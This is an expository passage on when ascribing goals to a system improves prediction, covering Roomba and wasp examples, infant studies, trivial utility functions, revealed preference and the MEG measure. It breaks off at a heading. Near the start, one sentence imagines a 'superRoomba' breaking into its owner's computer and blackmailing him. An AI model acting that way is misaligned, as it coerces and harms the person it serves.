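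The first commenter's side answered that the proofreader would stop, or at least look into it, if someone told him the truth, whereas nothing in the Roomba can register that it is failing. They imagined a "superRoomba" that considers whether somebody is holding it in the air, checks with a motion sensor, and then tries to get put down, if necessary by breaking into its owner's computer and blackmailing him.

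One of them proposed testing this contrast by playing a range of tricks on the machine and seeing how much the final state of the floor depends on the trick. The ordinary Roomba leaves the floor black if someone replaces its suction with a can of black spray paint, and dirtier than before if the surface gives off dirt when rubbed. The superRoomba would work out what had changed and finish with a clean floor each time. So once anyone interferes, "it will carry out its usual movements" is a better forecast for the ordinary robot than "the floor will be clean." For the superRoomba, the goal gives the right forecast even for tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but only because its inventors stipulated that it would succeed.

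Another commenter placed a "betterRoomba" between the two, with one extra sensor that stops the wheels when there is no weight on them. It copes with being lifted, but it has gained only one rule and would still paint the floor black. Because someone could keep adding sensors indefinitely, the commenter inferred that having beliefs and values is a matter of degree. Bennett's condition has the same consequence, because each new sensor makes the mechanical account longer, while the short description "it gets the floor clean" covers more of what happens.

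The best-known machine of this type comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). At each step the robot moves forward and scans its surroundings with a camera, and if the blue in the image passes a threshold, it fires a laser at that spot. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters, it shoots the hologram, to no effect, and ignores the projector. He also has someone fit a lens that swaps blue with yellow. The robot does nothing to prevent this unless that person is wearing blue, and afterwards it fires at yellow things.

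Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor" and says that the goal of removing blue belonged to whoever built it. Someone who still wanted to ascribe a goal to the robot could revise it to "reduce whatever the present camera registers as blue, except in holograms". Alexander compares this revision to fitting a curve too closely to the data. The revised goal is also useless for prediction, like the desires that Dennett tailored to his lectern.

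In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai asked readers to imagine a different robot that behaves the same way but does reason about consequences. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, assumes that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be no blue cells. Some readers thought it would be just as satisfied to alter its own camera, or to find a mirror and burn the camera out, while another thought it would keep shooting at whatever its model showed as blue. The original rule predicts this robot perfectly as long as it meets only ordinary blue objects, so the question of what it wants has practical consequences only when it comes across a mirror.

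### The digger wasp

Writers on the mind have long used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of a behaviour-executor. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again. In the familiar version, told by the engineer Dean Wooldridge in 1963, she repeated this forty times. Dennett retold the story over three decades, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical.

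*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre repeated the trick forty times on one wasp, but he also reported that wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Wooldridge probably took his version from a popular 1931 book, but he left out that book's account, in the same paragraph, of an American wasp that was not fooled for long.

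Later observers also got mixed results. George and Elizabeth Peckham found that the American wasp broke its routine after about four repetitions on each of two days and after seven on another. Gerard Baerends could make a related species repeat the routine up to twenty times. Walter Teschner got no more than three or four repetitions from another species, and noticed that some of his wasps used the trip inside to turn round and could not have pulled the prey in as they usually did without it.

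In the largest of these tests, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to fifteen different positions in turn. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten broke the pattern and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. Wooldridge's claim that the wasp never varies was wrong about the ten. But the twelve persistent wasps alone made 180 return visits, while wasps took the prey straight in only ten times. The rule "she will go inside again" therefore predicted a wasp's next move well, and much better than the simple goal of getting the prey underground as fast as possible.

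A more carefully specified goal gives better predictions. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly adaptive, because prey can easily get stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Someone who knew this would have expected the visits, but would have had to learn it by watching wasps. Other parts of their behaviour are more flexible. Baerends used plaster nests that let him change the number of caterpillars, and found that a wasp on her inspection visit checked the supply and her larva's growth, then adjusted what she brought for the rest of the day and even the day after. Teschner watched one wasp's caterpillar slide away from her six times on a steep slope. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, hauled it above the opening, and held it with her legs while she turned.

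The last wasp used a new means to an old end, which is the sort of case Bennett asks for, but it is a single observation. Keijzer concludes that nobody who has studied the question in the last hundred years thinks wasp behaviour is completely fixed or completely variable. A rule can therefore predict one part of an animal's behaviour better while a goal predicts another part better, and a forecaster has to find out which to use for each.

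### When infants ascribe goals

To learn what leads people to ascribe goals, psychologists have tested infants a few months old, who look longer at events they did not expect. In experiments that Amanda Woodward published in 1998, six-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. She then swapped the objects' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand repeated its old movement and grasped the other object than when it made a new movement to grasp the original one, which suggests that they had taken the object to be the goal.

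A hand might be a special case, so Luo and Baillargeon (2005), in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, showed five-month-olds a box that appeared to move by itself and went up to one of two objects. In two experiments, they found that infants this age ascribe goals to the box too.

The second object matters because reaching for the only toy on the table does not show a preference for it, just as the lectern's staying put does not show a desire to stay. In a related experiment, 7.5-month-olds saw a person reach for a toy egg with a toy tree beside it, while a control group saw the same reach without the tree. The toys then appeared in reversed positions. Infants who had seen both toys from the start looked longer when the person reached for the tree.

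Varied routes have a similar effect. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* predicted that young infants will ascribe goals even to unfamiliar objects if they reach the same end by different actions and produce a noticeable effect. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) tested infants with a moving box that slightly varied its approach to its target but always took an efficient path. The infants ascribed a goal to the box, and Csibra concluded that variability is the most important single behavioural cue. Moving without a push seems to matter less. According to *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration*, several experiments found that simple self-propelled movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to ascribe a goal.

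Once infants have ascribed a goal to an agent, they expect the agent to pursue it efficiently. In an experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds watched a figure approach an object. In the test, another figure removed the obstacle in its way, and the first figure then either went straight to the object or made a needless detour. The infants looked longer at the detour, for 17.3 seconds on average. The Bayes factor was about 324, so the results were about 324 times more probable if infants look longer at the detour than if they do not.

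These cues resemble Bennett's, but infants apply a much lower standard. A box that varies its path slightly would probably fail the unity condition, because one rule, "go to the target by a short path", covers all its trips, just as one rule covers the chameleon's tongue.

The experiments show when people ascribe goals, but not when doing so predicts well. The boxes and figures had no goals and moved as the experimenters arranged. Each of the 24 infants saw both the direct approach and the detour, so an infant who expected the figure to take the efficient path was correct about half of the test events, no better than chance.

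## Why some utility function always fits, and what gives it content

Richard Kennaway, who objected to giving the thermostat a utility function, was right that anyone can fit one to any system, and the proof is short. But utility functions can still give predictions that could turn out wrong, if the predictor limits which functions to allow before looking at the behaviour. Economists do this when they use utility functions to predict what people buy, and some of their predictions fail.

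### One for what happens, zero for the rest

Whatever policy π a system follows, it maximises the expected value of some utility function. One such function, u, assigns 1 to a history if every act in it is the one π prescribes in that situation, and 0 otherwise. A system that follows π always produces a history with utility 1, whatever else happens, so E(u | π) = 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1.

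The proof works for any policy, including that of a traveller who drives to the airport every morning, touches the terminal door and goes home, or a robot that only twitches. An observer who has seen a single history, and doesn't know what the system would have done otherwise, can use an even simpler function. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI researcher Alex Turner noted that humanity trivially maximises an objective worth 1 if the history of the universe turns out as it did and 0 otherwise. He did not think that maximising an objective described people well in any more meaningful sense.

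Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a well-known version of the proof in 2018, in which the system earns 1 point at every step where it does what its policy prescribes. A commenter noticed that this version can fail if the system is able to stop. Suppose a machine can run for up to 100 steps. Its policy is to stir a pot for two steps and switch itself off at the third, but to keep stirring if it is still running after that. Following the policy earns 3 points. If the machine doesn't switch itself off, it loses the third point but can earn 97 more by stirring, for a total of 99, so departing from the policy earns more than following it. Giving no points after the first departure solves the problem. Shah replied that he had been assuming a system that never stops, for which both scoring rules work.

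A forecaster must already know the policy to write down the trivial function, so the function saves no work. The traveller's tailor-made desire to take the number 12 bus to the florist has the same problem.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that seems to make having a utility function more demanding. It concerns lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that a person's preferences among lotteries can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if those preferences meet four conditions. The first three are completeness, transitivity and continuity. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good (completeness). If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A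 to C (transitivity), and some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good to her as B (continuity).

The fourth condition, independence, restricts preferences the most. Wei Dai explained in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* that under independence, what someone prefers to happen in one possible world should not depend on what happens in the others. Suppose a coin toss decides which fruit someone gets. If she prefers an apple to an orange on heads when tails brings an apple, she must still prefer the apple on heads when tails brings an orange.

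People break this condition in a pair of choices known as the Allais paradox, after the French economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, they can have a million pounds for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of a million or a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. The first answer implies that

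0.11 × u(1 million) > 0.10 × u(5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing),

and the second implies exactly the reverse. No function that depends only on the money can fit both answers, so the theorem does rule something out.

The two popular answers conflict with expected utility theory only because "nothing" counts as the same outcome in both choices. Someone who ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than someone who never had the offer. Suppose a million has utility 100, five million 115, nothing after turning down a certain million −100, and nothing otherwise 0. In the first choice, the certain million then has an expected utility of 100 and the gamble 99.5. In the second, the chance of a million has an expected utility of 11 and the chance of five million 11.5. Both popular answers now maximise expected utility.

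Philosophers call this fine individuation of outcomes, and treating whole histories as outcomes is the finest individuation possible. A commenter on Dai's post tried to refute independence with the example of someone who prefers whichever console, Nintendo or PlayStation, she has a game for. Dai answered that the console and the game are part of one world, and that independence applies only to combinations of events in different worlds. Within one world, the person's preferences can depend on any combination of events, including everything she has ever done.

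The theorem therefore allows the trivial function. It restricts how someone weighs outcomes against one another, but not what counts as an outcome or how much she values each. If outcomes are whole histories, she may value one history at 1 and all the others at 0. She would then have to choose consistently among gambles over those histories, but an observer will never see those choices, because each history can happen only once. In a world without chance, the theorem requires little more than transitivity, and ranking the actual history above every other is transitive.

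### The argument from coherence

This point matters to a dispute about advanced AI. Suppose a system will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and three pennies fewer. A very capable system would presumably not let anyone exploit it like this, so some writers inferred that it would behave as an expected-utility maximiser. Arguments of this kind are known as coherence arguments, and many of the writers who made them thought such maximisers dangerous.

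Shah objected to inferring goals from coherence. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his case into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximise a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between the two. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, since the agent could rate the history that occurred above every other. For example, the fruit trader could be coherent if it wants to have traded in a circle.

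Katja Grace disagreed with Shah about what to expect of AI systems. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence pushes systems towards having goals, even if it does not strictly require goals. A forecaster can accept Shah's first premise without settling that dispute. If he is told only that a system maximises some utility function, he has learned nothing about what it will do.

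Shah thought it would be useful to know that a system contains an explicit utility function and calculates with it. Such a function must be fairly simple, and he expected simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time. This prediction comes from a fact about how the system works, which narrows the possible functions before anyone watches it act.

### Choosing the class of functions beforehand

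People also speak of utility functions as though a system could easily lack one. LessWrong's topic page *Utility Functions* gives the fact that humans are highly exploitable as a reason to deny that they have coherent utility functions. If every possible behaviour maximises some function, that denial can only mean that people don't fit some restricted kind of function, such as one that depends only on money.

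In a 2019 essay, Hoagy tried to identify which restrictions on a utility function make it possible for choices to contradict it. He observed that the Allais paradox assumes a function from money to utility at one time. If people face the two choices at different times, and the function may change over time, it can fit any pair of answers. Even a function of money alone may be too flexible. Someone could value £1, £1.01 and £1.02 very differently, so choices that never involve the same amount twice cannot contradict each other.

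He contrasted this with a hospital that tries to save as many lives as possible, where a utility function clearly has content. Suppose the hospital spends £1 million on an operation that saves one person rather than keep the money. Then, from the same starting position, it keeps its money rather than spend £100,000 on a machine that saves ten people. To fit the first choice, a utility function must rate saving one life for £1 million at least as highly as keeping the money. To fit the second, it must rate keeping the money at least as highly as saving ten lives for £100,000. It must therefore rate the operation at least as highly as the machine. But the machine saves more lives for less money, so no function that always favours more lives and more money can fit both choices.

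Hoagy concluded that a predictor should choose a class of utility functions in advance and check it against the actions available to the system. The class can constrain behaviour only if the system's actions affect its expected utility under every function in the class. He called this condition necessary but not sufficient. It rules out the function that gives every outcome the same utility, since that function permits any action.

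The functions don't have to be smooth or sensible. Hoagy imagined someone who cares only about making the denominator of her bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms, as large as possible. Whether a utility function has content depends on the options as well as on the function. In ordinary life, knowing her preference would be of little use to a forecaster. But suppose her balance is 3/4 and she must multiply it by either 1/3 or 1/2. The results would be 1/4 and 3/8, so the forecaster can confidently predict that she will choose 1/2.

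Critics of utility theory often complain that even a rock maximises something. Hoagy answered that this description has no predictive power, because the class of functions needed to represent a rock's "decisions" is too broad and the rock has too little freedom of action. He added that a rock doesn't make decisions, but admitted that he was not sure how we know this and that we could not learn it from utility theory. A forecaster doesn't need to settle whether the rock makes decisions, because he already knows what it will do, as with Dennett's lectern.

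Adding regret to a utility function only after seeing someone's two answers to the Allais paradox explains nothing. But if we specify beforehand how much regret lowers utility, we can make predictions about other choices that could turn out to be wrong, such as how much more people will pay for insurance if they expect to find out what they missed.

### States of the world, and short descriptions

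Commenters on the posts by Shah and Hoagy proposed two general restrictions. One was to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on the actions that led to it. The other was to allow only functions with short descriptions.

As an example of what the first would exclude, suppose a robot moves from the kitchen to the hall to the study and back to the kitchen all day, although it could stop in any of them. A function over histories can reward going in circles. A function over states has to assign a value to being in each room, and the robot could then do at least as well by staying in the best one, so circling is optimal only if all three rooms are worth the same. Suppose also that every move drains the battery and that the allowed functions always rank more charge above less. Then none of them fits a robot that circles more than once, because it returns to each room with less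 charge and would have done better to stop at the best point of its first lap.

This restriction also excludes some ordinary behaviour. A woman who takes a circular walk every morning ends up back at her own front door, so if her utility depended only on her location, we would predict that she stays at home. Adding "has been for a walk today" to the state fixes this, but if the state records enough of the past, utility over states becomes utility over histories again. The commenter who made the proposal therefore required that the states contain no log of the system's actions.

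The vocabulary used for the states also matters. A reward defined over rooms has to be translated if the system starts to represent states differently, for example as positions on a grid. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids this by considering only reward functions that are automatically defined in every such vocabulary.

Shah did not object to studying utility over states, but he wanted a reason to assume that a given system has it. For trained systems, a defender of coherence arguments offered the reason that training graded on later results would remove any preference for cycling through the same states. Bennett similarly appealed to evolution to explain why an animal's various ways of getting food are no coincidence. Both reasons depend on knowing how the system came about, so a forecaster who lacks that knowledge can't rely on them.

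The second proposal, a limit on length, applies Occam's razor. An arbitrary rule for whether to heat at each of 41 temperatures takes 41 bits to write out, and so does the trivial function that rewards following it. Specifying one of 41 target temperatures takes only about 5.4 bits. One commenter suggested that ascribing goals is useful only if it compresses the description of the behaviour. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy has based a definition of goal-directedness on this idea.

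No real system could follow a completely arbitrary policy over long histories. Suppose a trader's decision could depend on the whole sequence of rises and falls over the previous 300 days. A table with one entry for each possible sequence would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real trader must therefore use a shorter rule, but that rule need not be a goal, since "always buy" is even shorter.

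A programmer can turn any program into a maximiser by adding a few lines that run the program, score the action it selects 1 and all others 0, and then take the action with the highest score. The resulting utility function is barely longer than the original program, so a simple limit on length that excluded it would have to exclude short programs too. A predictor therefore needs to ask whether the goal has a shorter description than the original program, not just whether it is short.

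### How a shopper can contradict herself

Economists have long restricted the utility functions they consider. In the revealed-preference approach, they assume that a shopper likes what she buys at least as much as anything else she could have afforded, and check whether her purchases are consistent. The basic test allows any function that depends only on what is in her basket, stays the same between shopping trips, and always ranks more above less. *Empirical Revealed Preference* (Crawford and De Rock, 2013) introduces these methods and assesses their strengths and drawbacks.

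Suppose a shopper has £10 to spend each day on bread and cheese, which she can buy in any quantity. On Monday, bread costs £1 a unit and cheese £2, and she buys 2 units of bread and 4 of cheese. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 units of bread and 2 of cheese. She spends the full £10 on both days.

With her £10 on Monday, she could have bought 5 of bread and 2.5 of cheese, which is more of both than in her Tuesday basket. Writing the bread first, this gives

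u(2, 4) ≥ u(5, 2.5) > u(4, 2).

On Tuesday, she could have bought 2.5 of bread and 5 of cheese, which is more of both than in her Monday basket. Therefore

u(4, 2) ≥ u(2.5, 5) > u(2, 4).

A utility function in the class could fit both purchases only if it ranked the Monday basket both above and below the Tuesday basket. No function can do that, so the two purchases rule out every function in the class, even though there are infinitely many.

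Each part of the restriction is necessary for this. If more did not have to be better, a function that gave every basket the same utility would fit. If tastes could change overnight, a function that ranked cheese higher on Monday and bread higher on Tuesday would fit. Like Hoagy's function of money and time, it depends on when the choice is made, and a function of this kind would fit any other pair of purchases too.

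Now suppose that both goods cost £1 on both days, and that she has £10 on Monday and £20 on Tuesday. If she spends all her money, nothing she buys can contradict the theory. The utility function "bread plus cheese" always ranks more above less, and it gives the same utility to every basket that uses up a day's budget, 10 on Monday and 20 on Tuesday. Whatever she buys is therefore among the best baskets she could afford. An economist who ran this test on a thousand such shoppers would learn nothing about them, because all of them would appear rational whatever they bought.

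Rising incomes can make a test worthless even if relative prices change. Suppose the prices swap as before, but her budget rises from £10 to £25. If she spends it all on Tuesday, any basket she buys would have cost at least £12.50 at Monday's prices (the cheapest is 12.5 units of bread and no cheese). She could not have afforded Tuesday's basket on Monday, so buying something else that day is no evidence about whether she liked it less.

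Missing information can also weaken a test. Shops often record a price only when somebody buys the item. Suppose our shopper spends her £10 on Tuesday on 5 loaves of bread at £2 each, and nobody records the price of cheese. Her purchases are inconsistent if cheese cost £1.50 or less and consistent if it cost more, so an economist who may fill in any price can always make them consistent. But *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) shows that a revealed-preference analysis can still be empirically meaningful without any assumptions about the missing prices.

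### Selten's measure

To judge a pass, an economist needs to know how easy it was. The economist Reinhard Selten analysed a simple measure in 1991, which subtracts the share of all possible choices that would pass the test from the share of people who actually pass:

predictive success = pass rate − share of possible choices that would pass.

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 if everyone passes a test that almost all possible choices would fail, and close to −1 if everyone fails a test that almost all possible choices would pass. A theory that permits every choice scores 0, because everyone passes but no choice could have failed.

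For the shopper with £10 and swapped prices, we can calculate the second term exactly. On Monday, she can buy from 0 to 10 units of bread, and she could also afford that basket at Tuesday's prices if it contains at most 3⅓ units, which is a third of the range. On Tuesday, she can buy from 0 to 5 units, and she could also afford that basket at Monday's prices if it contains at least 3⅓, which is also a third of the range. She contradicts herself only when both happen. If every quantity is equally likely, the probability of that is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so eight-ninths of all possible pairs of choices would pass.

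Our shopper failed the test, but most people who chose at random would pass it. Changing the prices doesn't help much. With two goods and two shopping trips, the forbidden share is always below a quarter, because the two fractions we multiplied always add up to less than 1.

Random choices are much less likely to pass the test when there are more shopping trips. If she faces each pair of prices n times, she is consistent only if she never buys less than 3⅓ of bread at the Monday prices, or never buys more than that at the Tuesday prices. The share of random choices that pass is 2 × (2/3)ⁿ − (2/3)²ⁿ. The table also shows the number of bits saved by a forecaster who knew in advance that she would be consistent and otherwise considered all choices equally likely.

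| Times she faces each pair of prices | Random choices that pass | Her score if she passes | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.75 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 3.4% | 0.97 | 4.86 |

For more complicated budgets, a computer can estimate the share by making thousands of random purchases and counting how many sets of them pass.

A high pass rate can therefore be less impressive than a low one. The theory scores only 0.06 if 95 of 100 shoppers pass the test with one trip at each pair of prices, but 0.57 if 60 pass with ten trips, even though the choices of the other 40 contradict it.

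Selten's measure adds little for making a precise theory even more precise, whereas the saving in bits can add a lot. A theory that correctly narrows the choices to 1% of the possibilities scores 0.99 on his measure and saves 6.6 bits, while one that correctly narrows them to one in a million scores 0.999999 and saves 19.9 bits. His measure has an advantage when a theory is sometimes wrong. If a forecaster was certain that all 100 shoppers would be consistent, the first failure would give a logarithmic score of minus infinity, but Selten's measure would subtract only one hundredth for each failure.

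### Household spending

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied Selten's measure to real purchases. They note that when data pass a revealed-preference test, it is hard to tell whether this is a triumph for economic theory or a warning that "almost anything goes". In an earlier working paper, Beatty and Crawford (2010) used a large, nationally representative survey that followed Spanish consumers over time and covered a broad range of goods. They found that accounting for the test's difficulty can radically change conclusions about how well the theory performs.

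The calculations for bread and cheese show how that can happen. A survey records whatever prices and incomes households face. If incomes mostly rise while relative prices barely move, few households face budgets that would allow them to choose inconsistently, so a pass rate near 100% is little evidence of consistent choice. An experimenter who can set the budgets should make them overlap, so that a basket a shopper might choose on one occasion is often affordable on another.

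Economists face the same trade-off when they loosen the theory to accommodate people whose choices contradict each other, because a looser theory is harder to refute but rules out fewer choices. *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics* considers two ways of working out what such people prefer. Both may leave some alternatives unranked, so they don't always determine what a person would choose, which puts their predictive power in question.

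A good score on Selten's measure still doesn't show that a shopper has goals, or that ascribing them is the best way to predict her. A shopper might spend half her money on bread and half on cheese out of habit, whatever they cost. She buys 5 of bread and 2.5 of cheese at the Monday prices, and 2.5 of bread and 5 of cheese at the Tuesday prices. These are exactly the baskets that maximise the amount of bread multiplied by the amount of cheese, so she passes however often an economist tests her. After ten trips at each pair of prices, she scores 0.97. But anyone who has noticed her habit can predict all twenty baskets exactly, while knowing only that she is consistent improves on a random guess by less than 5 bits.

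## Measuring the gain over a random guess

Selten's measure treats each shopper as either consistent or inconsistent, so a shopper who slips once counts the same as one who buys at random. But if a mouse finds the cheese four times out of five, anyone who knows that it likes cheese can predict it better than chance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score that allows for such mistakes, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better than a random guess a forecaster can predict a system by using a utility function and adjusting how competent he assumes the system to be. It is based on Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

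### From a utility function to a forecast

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares. The cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

The forecaster first chooses which variables to treat as decisions and which as outcomes. Here the decision is the mouse's move, and the outcome is whether it gets the cheese. He then chooses a utility function over the outcomes, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

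The utility function determines which move is best, but not how often the mouse will make it. A forecaster who put all his probability on the best move would score minus infinity at the mouse's first mistake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility the mouse could reach, from always missing the cheese to always getting it.

Several policies may have the same expected utility. A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time on either side has an expected utility of 0.6, and so does one that always gets it on the left but only 60% of the time on the right. For each level of expected utility, the forecaster takes the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, which here is the policy that treats both sides alike. Choosing any other policy would add an assumption, such as a preference for the left, that does not follow from the mouse's liking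 for cheese.

This leaves one candidate forecast for each level of competence. The forecaster keeps the one that best predicts the mouse and subtracts the score of a random guess. For a system with policy π and a utility function u, the formula is

MEG = max over m of E [ Σ ( log m(aₜ | sₜ) − log (1/Nₜ) ) ],

where m is one of the candidate forecasts, aₜ is the action the system takes at decision t, sₜ is what it has observed, and Nₜ is the size of its option set. The sum covers all the decisions in a run, and E is the average over the runs that π produces. The paper uses natural logarithms, so a score of 0.69 equals one bit.

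### The rationality parameter

For a single decision, all the candidate forecasts have the same form:

m(a | s) = exp(β × E(u | a, s)) / Σ exp(β × E(u | a′, s)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′. The number β is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly the forecast favours actions with higher expected utility. If β is 0, the forecast is a random guess. For the mouse, a β of 0.69 gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8, and a β of 2 gives it 0.98. As β grows without limit, the forecast approaches certainty that the mouse will take the best action. A negative β favours the worst one.

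When a system makes several decisions in a row, the forecast also has to account for what each action leads to. The forecaster works backwards from the last decision, assuming that the system will be just as rational at every later step.

A computer can find the best β by comparing the average utility that the system achieves with the average utility that a system following the forecast would achieve. It raises β if the real system's average is higher and lowers β if that average is lower. The forecast is most accurate when the two averages are equal. Its accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the search cannot get stuck at a false one.

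Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The best forecast also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess scores log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse therefore has a MEG of 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or one bit.

The mouse that always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60% of the time on the right also has a MEG of 0.19, because the best forecast based only on its liking for cheese still gives it an 80% chance of success on either side. A forecaster who also knew that the mouse does better on the left would gain 0.36 over a random guess. MEG excludes this extra gain because it comes from knowing the mouse's habits.

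A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a forecast with a negative β predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for any system that does worse than chance. The unsigned score is better for prediction, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it.

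These figures assume that the forecaster knows the mouse's policy. If he has only a record of some runs, he can average over those instead. The paper describes the result as an unbiased estimate, but it is too high when there are few runs, because he chooses β to fit the same moves that he then scores. A mouse that moves at random has a true MEG of 0, but after a single run some extreme value of β fits its one move perfectly, so the estimate is 0.69 whichever way the mouse went. With 100 runs, the average overestimate falls to about 0.005.

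### What the upper limit shows

Suppose the cheese can lie in any of four directions and the mouse always goes to it. A random guess scores log (1/4) = −1.39, so the mouse has a MEG of 1.39, or two bits. The perfect mouse with two directions is just as reliable, but its MEG is lower because it had fewer ways to go wrong.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG always lies between 0 and the sum of the logarithms of the option-set sizes:

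0 ≤ MEG ≤ Σ log Nₜ.

The gain can't fall below 0, because the random guess is always one of the candidate forecasts, and it can't exceed the upper limit, because no forecast has a logarithmic score above 0. A system that acts at random has a gain of 0. A system reaches the upper limit if it follows the uniquely best or uniquely worst policy for the utility function.

If two of the four directions lead to cheese instead of one, a mouse that always takes the same one of those two scores only log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. A forecaster who knows that the mouse likes cheese still can't predict which of the two it will take. For a single decision, MEG therefore equals the traveller's saving, log (N/K), if K of the N actions serve the goal and the system always takes one of those K.

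The upper limit grows with the number of decisions as well as the number of options. If the trader meets each of her ten market conditions once, she can score up to 10 × log 2 = 6.93 nats, or ten bits. This equals the logarithm of 1,024, the number of policies she could follow.

A system's maximum MEG can be lower than the number of bits needed to specify its policy. The mouse with two directions has four possible policies, or two bits, because it can go either way when the cheese is on the left and either way when it is on the right. But in any one run it sees the cheese on only one side, so its MEG cannot exceed one bit. MEG measures how much the goal helps predict the decisions the system faces in a run, which may not cover all of its possible behaviour.

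### Changing the scale, and goals out of reach

The units of a utility function are arbitrary. Someone who assigns the cheese a utility of 20 and its absence −20 describes the same preference as someone who assigns 1 and −1, but a measure that fixed β at 1 would still treat these as different goals. For the perfect mouse, the forecast based on utilities of 1 and −1 scores −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises its score to −0.018. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, doubling them makes the forecast too confident, so it goes from 0.17 better than a random guess to 0.13 worse.

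MEG avoids this problem by choosing the best β for each utility function. Doubling the utilities halves the best β, so the forecast stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, never changes the score.

They also prove that a system scores 0 for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. Suppose someone ascribes to the mouse a desire for rain tomorrow. Every policy the mouse could follow gives the same chance of rain, so the most random policy that gives that chance is to move at random. The forecast is then identical to the random guess, so it gains nothing. Dennett's lectern also scores 0, because it has only one option and log 1 = 0.

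Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find these cases troubling. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. Every way of moving is then equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They accept that the mouse's MEG is 0, but note that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there, and conclude that all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. They suggest the result may then depend on what we mean by "affecting" the utility.

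These cases are a problem only for someone who takes MEG to measure whether the mouse has a goal. A mouse might badly want cheese in a place that has none, and its MEG for cheese would still be 0. That score makes sense as a measure of prediction, because if every move leads to the same result, knowing that the mouse wants that result doesn't help to predict its move.

### When the utility function is unknown

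A forecaster often suspects that a system has a goal without knowing which one. He can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG among them. For example, he might consider every function that depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese. Because the scale makes no difference, he has only three cases to try: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

If the class of utility functions includes one that rewards a system for doing whatever it does, every system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues let the forecaster exclude that function by leaving the system's actions out of the utility function, and they mention a penalty for complicated functions as an alternative. Even then, the forecaster picks the function after seeing the behaviour, so it still has to be tested on new behaviour.

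They also prove a result about intermediate goals. Suppose a traveller's departure time affects whether she attends a wedding only by affecting whether she catches her plane. Then some utility function that depends on catching the plane gives her at least as high a score as any that depends on attending the wedding. The proof assigns to "on the plane" and "not on the plane" the average utility of what follows from each. Every departure time then has the same expected utility as before, so the forecasts don't change. A forecaster can therefore detect a distant goal by looking at a nearer result that the traveller has to reach first.

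### Two experiments beside a cliff

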